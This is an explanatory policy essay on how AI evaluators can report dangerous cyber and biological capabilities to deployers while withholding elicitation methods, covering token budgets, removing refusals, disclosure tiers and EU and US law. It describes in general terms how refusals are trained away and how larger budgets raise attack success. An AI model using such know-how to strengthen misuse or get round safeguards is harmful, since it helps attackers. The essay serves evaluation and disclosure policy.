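# Telling deployers about dangerous AI capabilities without revealing how they were elicited

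## Who finds the danger, who deploys the system and what must stay secret

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do serious harm or substantially help someone who means to. These evaluations usually cover weapons development and cyberattacks. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. Government institutes, private testing firms and academics also run dangerous-capability evaluations.

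When testers find that a model can do something dangerous, they also know how they got the model to do it. Companies that have built products on the model need to hear about the capability, but the method may need to stay secret because a criminal could follow it. It is hard to report one without the other, because a finding of this kind doesn't mean much until the reader knows something about how the testers obtained it.

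### Why the same model scores high and low

A plain question seldom shows the most that a model can do, so evaluators use other techniques to draw it out, which they call elicitation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, lists the general techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, several copies of the model that criticise one another, and an agent scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop and feeds back the results of its actions. Evaluators may also train the model further, or remove its refusals (its trained habit of declining harmful requests). AISI cites research that found elicitation can improve a model about as much as using five to twenty times more computing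 power in training. These techniques are public, but an evaluator might want to hide the exact method that worked on a particular model.

The simplest way to elicit more capability is to let the model run for longer. Testers measure this in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and most tests stop at a fixed number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how this limit affected one recent model's time horizon for cyber tasks, meaning the length of task, in skilled human time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The same model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours with 50 million. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model that AISI tested finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

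Budgets like these are not expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes private cyber tests that AISI and the security firm Irregular each ran at high token limits. AISI's runs, capped at 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a risk threshold. An evaluator with a tight budget can therefore report a low score in good faith, while an attacker who spends a little more gets a much better result.

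The effect of a larger token budget varies a good deal by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that ten times the usual tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, averaged over six models that differed widely. On a medical benchmark, a budget several hundred times the usual one added almost nothing. The paper also points out that scores at high budgets indicate what a well-funded attacker could do, while scores at low budgets indicate how many other people could do it.

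Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) say in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about one test configuration. They audited the academic literature and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. Most of those academics had nothing to hide, but an evaluator with a hazardous method has a reason to leave the configuration out, which makes the reader even worse off.

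Evaluations that find no dangerous capability need the same care. *The Elicitation Game*, a study that tested elicitation techniques on models with deliberately hidden abilities, notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release. The EU code tries to address this by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Each result therefore applies to a particular kind of attacker. A finding that a model can do something for a government laboratory calls for a different response than a finding that it can do the same for a bored teenager.

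### The four parties, and what each can change

The evaluator runs the test and knows the method, while the developer trained the model. They are sometimes the same company, but when they aren't, the evaluator depends on the developer for access. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators often want a version without safeguards because it shows the upper limit of what the model can do, and because comparing it with the ordinary version shows how much the safeguards achieve. Results from the version without safeguards may not carry over to the product on sale, so anyone who receives them needs to know which version the evaluator used.

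The intermediary passes findings from the evaluator to the people who run the model. A government institute, an industry forum or an independent assessor can do this job. An evaluator may have a contract with one developer but no relationship with the hundreds of firms downstream, and those firms have little reason to trust a stranger's warning. The intermediary may hold the full elicitation method or only a summary.

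The deployer uses the model or offers it to others. The EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a deployer is a body "using an AI system under its authority", while a company that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider", whether or not the model is its own. The broader sense is more useful here because all these firms may have to act on the same warning, though what they can do about it differs.

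A developer that serves its own model has the most ways to respond. It can retrain the model, tighten its refusals, add filters that screen requests and answers, close accounts, or withdraw the model. It also has the strongest case for seeing the elicitation method, because it may not be able to fix the fault without it.

A company that builds on another firm's model usually rents access and cannot alter the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. But it controls nearly everything else about its product: the standing instructions, the tools and passwords, which customers may use it, what it records, and which actions need a person's approval. It can also switch to another model, at some cost. An organisation that uses a finished product, such as a hospital with an AI assistant in its office software, has fewer options. It can change the settings, restrict which staff use the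 product, disconnect it from sensitive systems, or turn it off.

Hosts of open-weight models can only partly control how those models are used, because the developers have published the weights for anyone to download. A host can filter traffic on its own servers or take the model down, but other copies stay in circulation, and anyone with a copy can train it not to refuse. AISI has already published cyber results for two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it chose as candidates for the strongest open-weight model at release.

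The hospital would have no use for the elicitation method. The firm that builds on a rented model is the hard case, because without the method it has to rely on someone else's word instead of testing whether the danger applies to its own product.

### Three reasons to protect a method

The most obvious reason to keep the method secret is that it helps attackers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that publishing everything about a misuse test would hand out "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". The department wants evaluators to withhold from the public any feature of the metrics, protocol or test sets that could assist misuse, and to consider what readers could infer from the rest. It would have evaluators give more detail to trusted bodies and developers.

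*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility of its spread, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Working instructions for misuse are an obvious example. A less obvious one is an attention hazard, which arises when someone points people towards a harmful possibility, even without details. The sentence "this model can break into company networks" contains no method, but it gives an attacker a reason to rent that model and to keep trying when the first attempts fail. A sanitised report, from which the evaluator or intermediary has removed the method and other hazardous detail, can still carry this risk.

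Secrecy helps more when the method is hard to find. If a result takes only a large token budget, any competent attacker will reach it, and withholding that fact mainly hurts defenders. If it took specialists weeks, withholding the method probably gives the developer some time for repairs. Evaluators can't easily tell which situation they are in, because they know how long the work took them but have to guess how long it would take someone else. Silence also does harm, because firms that underrate a model take too few precautions with it, and the people keenest to exploit the model may already know it better than the firms do.

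The second reason for secrecy is that a developer that knows the test can train to it. If the questions leak into training data, later scores no longer show what the model can do with new problems. Even a description of the scoring may spoil a test, since a developer can then change the score without changing the underlying capability. Bucknall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The risk of exposure is greatest when the evaluator reaches the model through the developer's own servers, where the developer could record every question. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, with the fully private part held back.

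Telling the developer everything about a successful attack helps it fix the vulnerability before attackers exploit it. But the developer could also use that information to train to the test, so an evaluator who wants to keep the test valid should share as little as possible. One compromise is to give the developer the record of a successful attack and keep the rest of the test set for checking the repair.

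The third reason is that the method may belong to someone. A commercial testing firm makes its money from its private tests. A state's tests may contain secrets. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the ability to bring national-security expertise into a test as an advantage of state evaluators, and the US nuclear agency's work with Anthropic is an example. Developers have property to protect too. Bucknall and colleagues note that details of a model's safeguards are commercially sensitive and would also help anyone trying to get round them.

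These reasons for secrecy expire at different times. A trick loses most of its value to attackers once the developer has blocked it everywhere, which may never happen for an open-weight model. A test set needs no protection after the evaluator retires it. Classified material stays secret until a government declassifies it. An intermediary should therefore ask the evaluator for the reason for each redaction (a passage removed from a report), or it will not know when it can restore the passage.

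### Useful, safe and believable

Bucknall and colleagues use set notation to describe the conflict between a model's evaluator, E, and its owner, M. P_E is the information the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is the information the owner needs from the evaluator. If these sets overlap (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. If the evaluator also needs information that the owner wants to keep private (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), the problem is mutual.

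The same notation can describe a deployer D, who needs the facts in R_D. The problem is the overlap P_E ∩ R_D, which the intermediary must shrink by finding facts outside P_E that would serve the deployer nearly as well. A test's token budget, or the number of days it took, may be such a fact.

A report to a deployer has to be useful enough to act on, safe if it leaks, and believable to someone who did not see the test. Removing detail makes the report safer but less useful, because the deployer can no longer compare the tested set-up with its own. It also makes the report less believable, because readers normally check a technical claim by repeating the test or looking for faults in the procedure, and both require the method. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators specify their protocol choices explicitly, above all where safety or policy is at stake, but those are also the tests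 whose protocols evaluators have most reason to hide.

In a fictional case, an evaluator tests a model, M, on a simulated company network. M reaches its target in 1 of 20 attempts with the settings from the developer's published tests, and in 9 of 20 with the evaluator's method. The evaluator used the version on general sale, so anyone with an account and the method could expect similar results. A software company that had no part in the test rents M from the developer and has built an agent on it. The agent looks after servers for 40 clients. It reads fault reports, runs commands and holds administrator passwords. A national institute has the evaluator's findings and must decide what to tell the company.

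The invented result is plausible. AISI published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on simulated networks with a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit. The model failed to complete one network, which included industrial control systems, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily show weakness on the industrial side, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a newer checkpoint of the same model later became the first to solve both of AISI's simulated networks from end to end.

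Suppose the institute tells the software company only that M can carry out network intrusions under some conditions. An attacker who read this would learn little beyond which model to try, but the company would not learn much more. It could not tell whether its agent meets the conditions, whether taking away the passwords would help, or whether the 9 successes, which the message doesn't mention, took a team of specialists three months or one person an afternoon. It might also wonder whether the institute was merely being cautious, and would have to weigh that doubt when deciding whether to interrupt service to 40 clients.

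If the institute instead sent the whole file, the company's engineers could run the attack against their own agent and soon learn whether it works. But any employee who kept a copy, or anyone who broke into the company's email, could also run the attack.

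## What the deployer has to decide and what the law entitles it to know

A company that learns of a dangerous capability in a model it uses can carry on as before, restrict its users or the model's tools, add monitoring, switch to another version of the model, or withdraw the product. The right choice depends on a few facts, which rarely include how the capability was elicited.

| Choice | Facts that would favour it |
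|---|---|
| Carry on | The finding concerns a version or setting that the deployer doesn't use, or the deployer's existing safeguards already stop the attack |
| Restrict users or tools | The harm depends on a tool, a password or a type of customer that the deployer can do without |
| Add monitoring | The attack takes many attempts or many hours, so staff have a chance to notice it |
| Switch version | Evaluators tested another version just as hard and did not find the capability |
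| Withdraw | The harm is severe, an unskilled attacker could cause it, safeguards don't help and no repair is due soon |

A deployer first needs to know which versions and settings are affected. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wants evaluators to report the version they tested and any settings that could change the result, such as the model's standing instructions, so that readers can relate the result to their own use. An intermediary can often help deployers do this without listing every setting. For example, it could tell them that the finding applies to any product that lets the model run commands. Switching to an older version with no reported problems needs some care, because that version may only have been tested less thoroughly.

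The type of harm determines how much the deployer can do. If the finding concerns network intrusion, an agent that holds administrator passwords is a much bigger worry than a chatbot. If it concerns biological weapons, the passwords hardly matter, and a firm that repairs servers could block the whole subject without losing customers. Either way, the deployer can only reduce harm done through its own product, and it can't stop an attacker who rents the same model directly from the developer.

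How much skill and persistence an attack takes affects how likely it is and how useful monitoring would be. The Canadian department distinguishes tests of a single attempt from tests in which someone asks for the same thing in hundreds of different ways. Staff can spot the trail left by hundreds of attempts, but they may not look until after a single attempt has succeeded.

Some deployers do need part of the method. A company that hosts an open-weight model and wants to filter dangerous requests needs examples of them, but not the evaluator's tools or test network. A filter built from a general description would probably miss many dangerous requests and block many harmless ones. A deployer that wants to search its old logs for earlier attacks needs to know what the requests look like, too. Part of the method is also necessary when a deployer's product differs so much from anything the evaluator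 tested that only a new test would show whether the finding applies.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

In the fictional case, the software company could take the administrator passwords away from its agent and have staff run the sensitive commands. This would cost 1 million euros over the next year. If the capability is real, meaning that an attacker could use the company's agent to break into clients' networks, the restriction would avert an expected loss of 4 million euros. If it isn't real, the company would spend the money without averting any loss.

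Call the probability that the capability is real p, the cost of the restriction C, and the loss it would avert L. The restriction is worth its cost when

pL > C, or p > C/L = 1/4.

The action threshold, p*, is therefore 1/4. The company should restrict the agent if it puts the chance that the capability is real above one in four, even if it thinks the finding is probably wrong.

Some facts change the threshold itself. Suppose the 4 million comes from a possible break-in that would cost 50 million, and the restriction would cut the chance of it happening during the year from 10% to 2%: (0.10 − 0.02) × 50 million = 4 million. If the institute adds that the attack took specialists several months, the company might lower those estimates to 2.5% and 0.5%. The restriction would then avert only 1 million, p* would rise to 1, and the company would at best break even. If the attack instead took one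 person an afternoon, the estimates would go up and the threshold would fall.

The expected repair date also affects p*. Suppose 600,000 euros of the cost is for rebuilding the agent and the other 400,000 is for staff time over the year. If the developer will repair the model in three months, the restriction would cost 700,000 euros and avert about 1 million, so p* would be 0.7.

A cheaper option would also change the decision. Suppose the company could monitor the agent for 200,000 euros and avert half the loss, or 2 million. Monitoring would be worth its cost when p is above 0.1. The full restriction would beat monitoring only when 4p − 1 > 2p − 0.2, that is, when p is above 0.4. Having a cheap partial measure therefore lowers the p at which some action is justified and raises the p at which the full restriction is.

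Other facts change p but not the threshold. Suppose the company is 80% sure that the institute is right about M (how far it should trust a report it can't check is a separate question) but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the evaluator tested the version the company rents. If the finding doesn't apply to any other version, p = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. This is just under the threshold, so the company carries on. One sentence confirming that the evaluator tested the version on general sale would raise p to 0.8.

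We can use the same numbers to estimate roughly what each fact is worth to the company. If it doesn't know the version, it carries on and faces an expected avoidable loss of 0.24 × 4 million, or 960,000 euros. If it could find out, there is a 30% chance that it would spend 1 million on the restriction and a 70% chance that it would not need to, for an expected cost of 300,000 euros. The sentence about the version is therefore worth 660,000 euros to the company.

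Suppose the company also received the method and could settle the matter with its own test. It would save the 1 million whenever the version matches but the institute is wrong, which happens 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. The method is therefore worth 60,000 euros, less than a tenth of the value of the sentence. It would be worth more to a company that trusted the institute less. All these figures are invented, but I expect the same pattern wherever the deployer doesn't know whether a finding applies to it.

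The 4 million includes only the company's own losses. If a break-in would cost clients and strangers another 4 million, the institute would want the company to act whenever p is above 1/8. If p is between 1/8 and 1/4, the institute and the company would disagree about whether to act, even if they agreed on every fact.

### Results before and after safeguards

A deployer needs results for the model both with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that either result alone can mislead. The result without safeguards estimates what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights, while the result with safeguards applies to the model roughly as customers get it. Neither sets an upper limit on the harm, because elicitation can miss a capability and people keep finding new ways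 to bypass safeguards.

The release decision depends on both results. If a model has no dangerous capabilities and refuses dangerous requests, Bowen and colleagues think it is probably safe to rent out or publish. If it has no dangerous capabilities but rarely refuses, it may still be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before releasing a stronger model. A dangerous model that refuses consistently may be fit to rent out with restrictions, but the developer shouldn't publish its weights, or let customers train it further without highly reliable safeguards. If a dangerous model complies with dangerous requests, the developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release.

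When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, they rarely found both results. Meta had published one sentence about weapons risks from its Llama 3.1 model, and readers couldn't tell which version it described. Google had published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. But it let customers train two versions of the model on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove. A customer that trained one of these versions could learn little about its own product from Google's results.

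How a deployer should use the two results depends on what it has done to the safeguards. A company that rents a model and leaves the safeguards unchanged can treat the result after safeguards as a minimum estimate of its present exposure, and the result before safeguards as a guide to how bad it would be if they failed. Training the model further, even for an innocent purpose, may weaken its refusals, so a company that does this should plan around the result before safeguards until someone tests the new version. A company that hosts open weights should do the same, because it doesn't get the filters on the developer's servers.

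In the fictional case, M succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts with the developer's safeguards on. If a version without safeguards succeeded in 10 of 20, the developer's safeguards would be doing very little against this attack, and the company would have to rely on its own.

### What EU law gives companies that build on a model

The EU's AI Act entitles some deployers to information from the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of a general-purpose model must provide information, and keep it up to date, for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The information must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

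The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that a developer must give companies that integrate its model. This includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence, as well as the tools needed to integrate it and information about the training and testing data. The list does not include evaluation results, which the developer must document and show on request to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, and to national authorities.

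A company that wants to know about dangerous capabilities therefore has to rely on the general duty. It has a decent argument, since a firm that gives administrator passwords to a model can hardly understand the model's capabilities if nobody has told the firm that the model can break into networks. The developer could reply that a result that requires unusual elicitation is not a capability of the ordinary product. Article 53 doesn't settle this, but the reply is weak when the evaluator used the version on general sale.

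The developer may withhold information to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but public safety is not a listed ground. A developer that wants to withhold a method because it is dangerous would have to argue either that companies using the model can understand it without the method, which will usually be true, or that the method is also a business secret.

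The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but it is more specific about what companies can request. Developers that sign its transparency chapter commit to providing, on request, the additional information a company needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations relevant to its own system. They commit to doing so within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, and the same protections for business secrets apply. Companies that receive a model's documentation must keep it confidential and secure.

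Article 53 doesn't entitle the hospital in the earlier example to any information, because the hospital only uses a finished product. The article also exempts developers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model belongs to the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most advanced models. A company that hosts a less advanced open-weight model may therefore find that nobody is required to answer its questions. Because the duty falls on developers, an institute or private evaluator that discovers a danger doesn't have to tell deployers under this article.

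A company that modifies a model may take on duties of its own. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, Commission guidance from July 2025 sets out when such a company becomes the provider of the modified version. The code limits that company's transparency commitments to the modification. A company that removes safeguards and sells the result could therefore owe its customers an explanation of what it changed.

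### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives deployers access to published documents but no right to request more information. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also state how much outside evaluators were involved.

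Many findings that matter to a deployer would fall outside these summaries. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The software company's 50-million-euro break-in is far too small to count. A cyberattack also counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step might not qualify at any size. The developer has to publish when it releases the model, and an evaluator may discover the capability months later. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the publication rules don't require it to announce what it has learned since release.

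Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A deployer can therefore learn that something is missing and roughly why, but the redaction rule gives it no right to see the original. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can also easily avoid the duty to justify by writing a short summary that never mentions the method, so that there is no redaction to explain.

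Martinez (2025) points out in a commentary on the law that the right to redact covers only published documents. Martinez sees a difficulty for developers that hold other firms' secrets under non-disclosure agreements, as they often do when outsiders help evaluate a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The publication and redaction rules in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) match California's almost word for word. Neither state explicitly requires results from both before and after safeguards. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act creates no private right to sue, so a deployer that suspects a developer of hiding too much can't sue under it.

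Companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models don't count as frontier developers under the Act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act's duties therefore don't apply to them, but it also gives them no special access to information. This could change, because the state office that will administer the Act may consider additional reporting and publication requirements.

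The fictional software company's most promising step is to write to M's developer, if the developer has signed the EU code and sells M in the EU. The company could ask which versions the finding covers, whether the evaluator tested them with safeguards on, and when a repair is due. An answer would be worth several hundred thousand euros. Assuming the expected loss accrues evenly through the year, waiting 14 days for the answer would cost about 153,000 euros if the capability is real, or an expected 37,000 or so at p = 0.24. But the developer can't answer if the evaluator never gave it the findings, and in that case the company has only what the institute decides to tell it.

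## Sorting the facts by who may see them

The institute in the fictional case can break its findings into separate facts and decide who gets each one, so it doesn't have to choose between sharing one vague sentence and sharing the whole file. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a scheme for doing this with biological evaluations.

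The Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025 and doesn't seem to have revised it. Its *Publications* page listed no newer version on 10 September 2026. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) still links to the 2025 tiers and lists standard disclosure norms as future work.

### Three tiers for biological evaluations

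Under this precautionary scheme, evaluators should share a fact more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. An asterisk marks an item whose tier may change depending on the result.

| Tier | Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific domain, high-level methods, full methods and results for public benchmarks, profile of human participants, models tested\*, task examples\*, analysis methodology\*, key high-level findings\*, study limitations |
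| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*, in-depth methods, detailed analysis of results\*, high-level model enhancements\* |
| Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific model vulnerabilities\*, training data, private datasets |

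The public items let outsiders judge the quality of a study. For example, if volunteers with a model's help did no better than volunteers without it, readers need to know how much biology the volunteers knew and whether they had used such a model before. The Frontier Model Forum also wants one sample question from each benchmark made public, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. Findings appear as scores and overall risk levels, before and after safeguards.

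Information reserved for trusted networks helps experts improve the tests but would also help an attacker. A fully specified threat model, which sets out who might cause the harm and how, is useful to both. For the gravest threats, the Forum would keep most of the threat model private even from trusted experts. In-depth methods belong in the trusted-network tier because they may include hazardous datasets or a firm's own benchmarks.

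The private tier covers facts that the Forum considers too dangerous even for trusted networks. The clearest example is how to exploit a particular model by a particular method. The Forum would let this information spread further once the developer has repaired the model, or after a set time such as 12 months. A set time makes less sense for an open-weight model, because old copies never get the repair.

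### When the result decides the tier

An evaluator should normally name the models it tested. But if the results show that one has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk, the Frontier Model Forum says the evaluator should not publish that information. Sample tasks that contain hazardous details also move out of the public tier, as do parts of the analysis that point to ways of misusing the model. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the public may get little more than an overall risk level.

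The Forum gives conflicting advice on whether to name a publicly available model that has a dangerous vulnerability. It tells evaluators to name models that are already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. But it also tells them not to publish which model has a dangerous vulnerability, and makes no exception for models on sale. If M's weakness were biological, both rules would apply to it. Withholding the name is probably better while a fix is a few months away. The case for naming the model is stronger when its weights are already public and nobody can recall them.

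A disclosure rule that depends on the test result can also reveal that result. If an evaluator says it tested six models and names the five that did well, anyone who knows the market can guess the sixth. The evaluator can avoid this by deciding before the test what it will publish at once and what it will hold back until a set date, whatever the results. The drawback is that this also delays good results.

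### Where elicitation falls

The Frontier Model Forum calls elicitation techniques "model enhancements" and puts even a high-level account of them in the trusted tier. It puts methods that exploit a specific weakness in the private tier. Only in that tier does it name deployers as possible recipients, among the people for whom a vulnerability is "decision relevant".

Oddly, the software company that rents M could therefore ask for the exploit itself, because it bears on the company's decision, but the Forum doesn't list the company among those who may see the general account of the elicitation. The company might count as a "key vendor". An intermediary such as the institute fits the list more easily, as a government agency or third-party facilitator. The Forum would also allow a warning among trusted networks that a model can be exploited, as long as it reveals neither the model nor the method,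 but that is of little use to a company that needs to know whether to worry about M.

The Forum doesn't define "decision relevant", and a loose reading would let almost every deployer see the method. The method was worth 60,000 euros to the software company when it didn't know which version the evaluator had tested. Once it knows that the finding concerns its own version, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 1 million = 200,000 euros. If a leak would cost other firms 20 million euros, a 1% chance that the company leaks the method would cancel the benefit. Few companies could promise a lower risk than that, and the institute would have to repeat the calculation for every firm that asked. Under a sensible reading, a fact would therefore be "decision relevant" only if it is worth more to the recipient than the expected cost of a leak and no safer fact would be nearly as useful.

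The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about publishing elicitation details. Many wanted the details public because readers need them to interpret a score and other researchers need them to reproduce it. Others objected that publication could draw malicious users' attention to dangerous capabilities and help them misuse models. The Forum found too little consensus to put the details in the public tier. Its compromise, given in a footnote, is that evaluators may publish an estimate of the effort, such as the number of hours spent, or general principles, such as the use of tools. Anything more detailed should go to trusted networks or stay private.

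Hours alone are a poor measure of effort. Ten hours of a specialist's time is different from ten hours of a beginner's, and AISI's cyber runs show that a larger token budget can raise a score for about 10 dollars and hardly any labour. A deployer would learn much more from a statement of effort, which gives the time, skill, access and money a result took, without the steps.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, is closer to the view of the experts who wanted publication. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Under the standard, developers should publicly describe their elicitation techniques in sufficient detail. If some of the detail is hazardous, they should leave it out, give it to an independent third party such as a government institute,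 and publish a statement from that party.

Developers haven't settled on a common practice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. Each report included useful details that the other two left out.

Much of this dispute is about details that carry very different risks. AISI already publishes the general techniques, so an evaluator that refuses to say whether it used them deprives readers of context and hardly slows down an attacker. The exact combination that worked on an unrepaired model would help an attacker much more. It is harder to decide what to do with details between these extremes, such as the kind of further training that helped most. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing outside evaluators inside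 AI companies, proposes that evaluators could state whether redactions are material to their conclusions. This would be useful for the in-between details, because a deployer that reads "immaterial" at least knows that the missing passage wouldn't change the finding.

None of this works if the evaluator kept poor records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to record every change they make during elicitation, why they made it and what effect it had, as well as the settings they tried and dropped. They should also record whether safeguards were on and how they got round them. The record is meant to let others judge whether the test was fair, but the network doesn't say evaluators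 must publish it, so an evaluator could show it only to an institute.

### Canada starts from openness

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance on what evaluators should share, published on 8 July 2026, sorts information by audience. The public should get enough to understand the results, with as little risk of misuse as possible. Trusted actors, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, may get more sensitive information under suitable controls. Developers and "system owners" may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to make their systems safer. A company that builds its own agent on a rented model could reasonably call itself a system owner.

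Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold:

- **Hazardous datasets.** A test of weapons knowledge may contain detailed questions with correct answers, which are dangerous whatever the model scores. Evaluators may share them with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need. Everyone else should get an account of how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, perhaps with synthetic examples.
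- **Insights from adversarial testing.** Evaluators can send methods for getting round safeguards securely to the developer or to a government institute, and give the public only a high-level description.
- **Test sets that could leak into training data.** Evaluators should keep back a large share of the questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones has probably trained on them.

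Outside these exceptions, the default is to "maximize transparency". AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian post as a case for maximum transparency.

The Canadian institute and the Forum would both publish the purpose and limits of a study, and neither would publish a working attack. They differ when nobody knows whether a fact is dangerous. The Forum would restrict the fact until someone shows that it is safe to share, while the Canadian institute would publish it unless the evaluator has a reason not to. If an unremarkable piece of agent software raised M's score, evaluators would share it with trusted networks under the Forum's scheme but would probably publish it under the Canadian guidance.

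The better default depends on how bad a mistake would be. Let b be the benefit of publishing a fact, h the harm if the fact helps an attacker, and r the probability that it does. Publishing is worthwhile when b > rh, or r < b/h. If the possible harm is 50 times the benefit, the evaluator should publish only when r is below 2%, which roughly matches the high confidence that the Forum demands. If the harm is twice the benefit, the evaluator can publish whenever r is below 50%. Precaution is therefore easier to defend for biological weapons, which the Forum had in mind, than for most other subjects in the Canadian guidance. Precaution also serves the commercial interests of the Forum's members, who sell the models and have reason to keep bad results quiet.

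### What the public gains from knowing, and who else learns

Officials and companies prepare for the dangers they know about. People who work with advanced models every day already have a fair idea of what the models can do, so a published capability finding mainly informs outsiders such as legislators, hospital managers, and firms that are about to give a model their passwords. Publishing an evaluation also lets other researchers find mistakes in it, while a false alarm shared only within a trusted network may go uncorrected for years.

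Many would-be attackers are outsiders too, which is why the Frontier Model Forum worries about attention hazards. That worry is strongest when a report points to something few people had thought of, or to one model with an unrepaired weakness. It is much weaker when the possibility is common knowledge. Criminals already know that AI models can help with hacking, and AISI publishes cyber results for open-weight models by name. Evaluators can therefore usually publish what current models can do in general, while being more careful about saying which model is currently easiest to misuse.

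### Does a claim of inability deserve more openness?

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more transparency when a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. The Forum calls this argument an "inability safety claim". If the model does lack the capability, an account of the test is less useful to attackers. Outsiders also need the account to check the claim.

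The need to check is the better argument, as M's scores show. Suppose its success rates are exactly 5% with the developer's published settings and 45% with the evaluator's method. The chance that ten attempts all fail is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, with the published settings and 0.55¹⁰, or about 1 in 400, with the evaluator's method. A reader might start out thinking it equally likely that M has the capability and that it would fail every time. After ten failures with the published settings, that reader should still put the chance that M has the capability at about 37%. After ten failures with the evaluator's method, it would be about 0.25%. A reader therefore learns very little from "ten attempts, no success" without knowing how hard the evaluator tried. One genuine success, however, shows that the model can do the task in the tested set-up, whatever the method was.

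The argument that disclosure is harmless when a model lacks a capability is less convincing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests can't in general rule out a harmful capability. If the model does have the capability, an attacker who reads a full account of the test learns which approaches to skip. A technique that failed on this year's model may work on next year's, and test questions about weapons are just as hazardous to disclose when the model gets them wrong.

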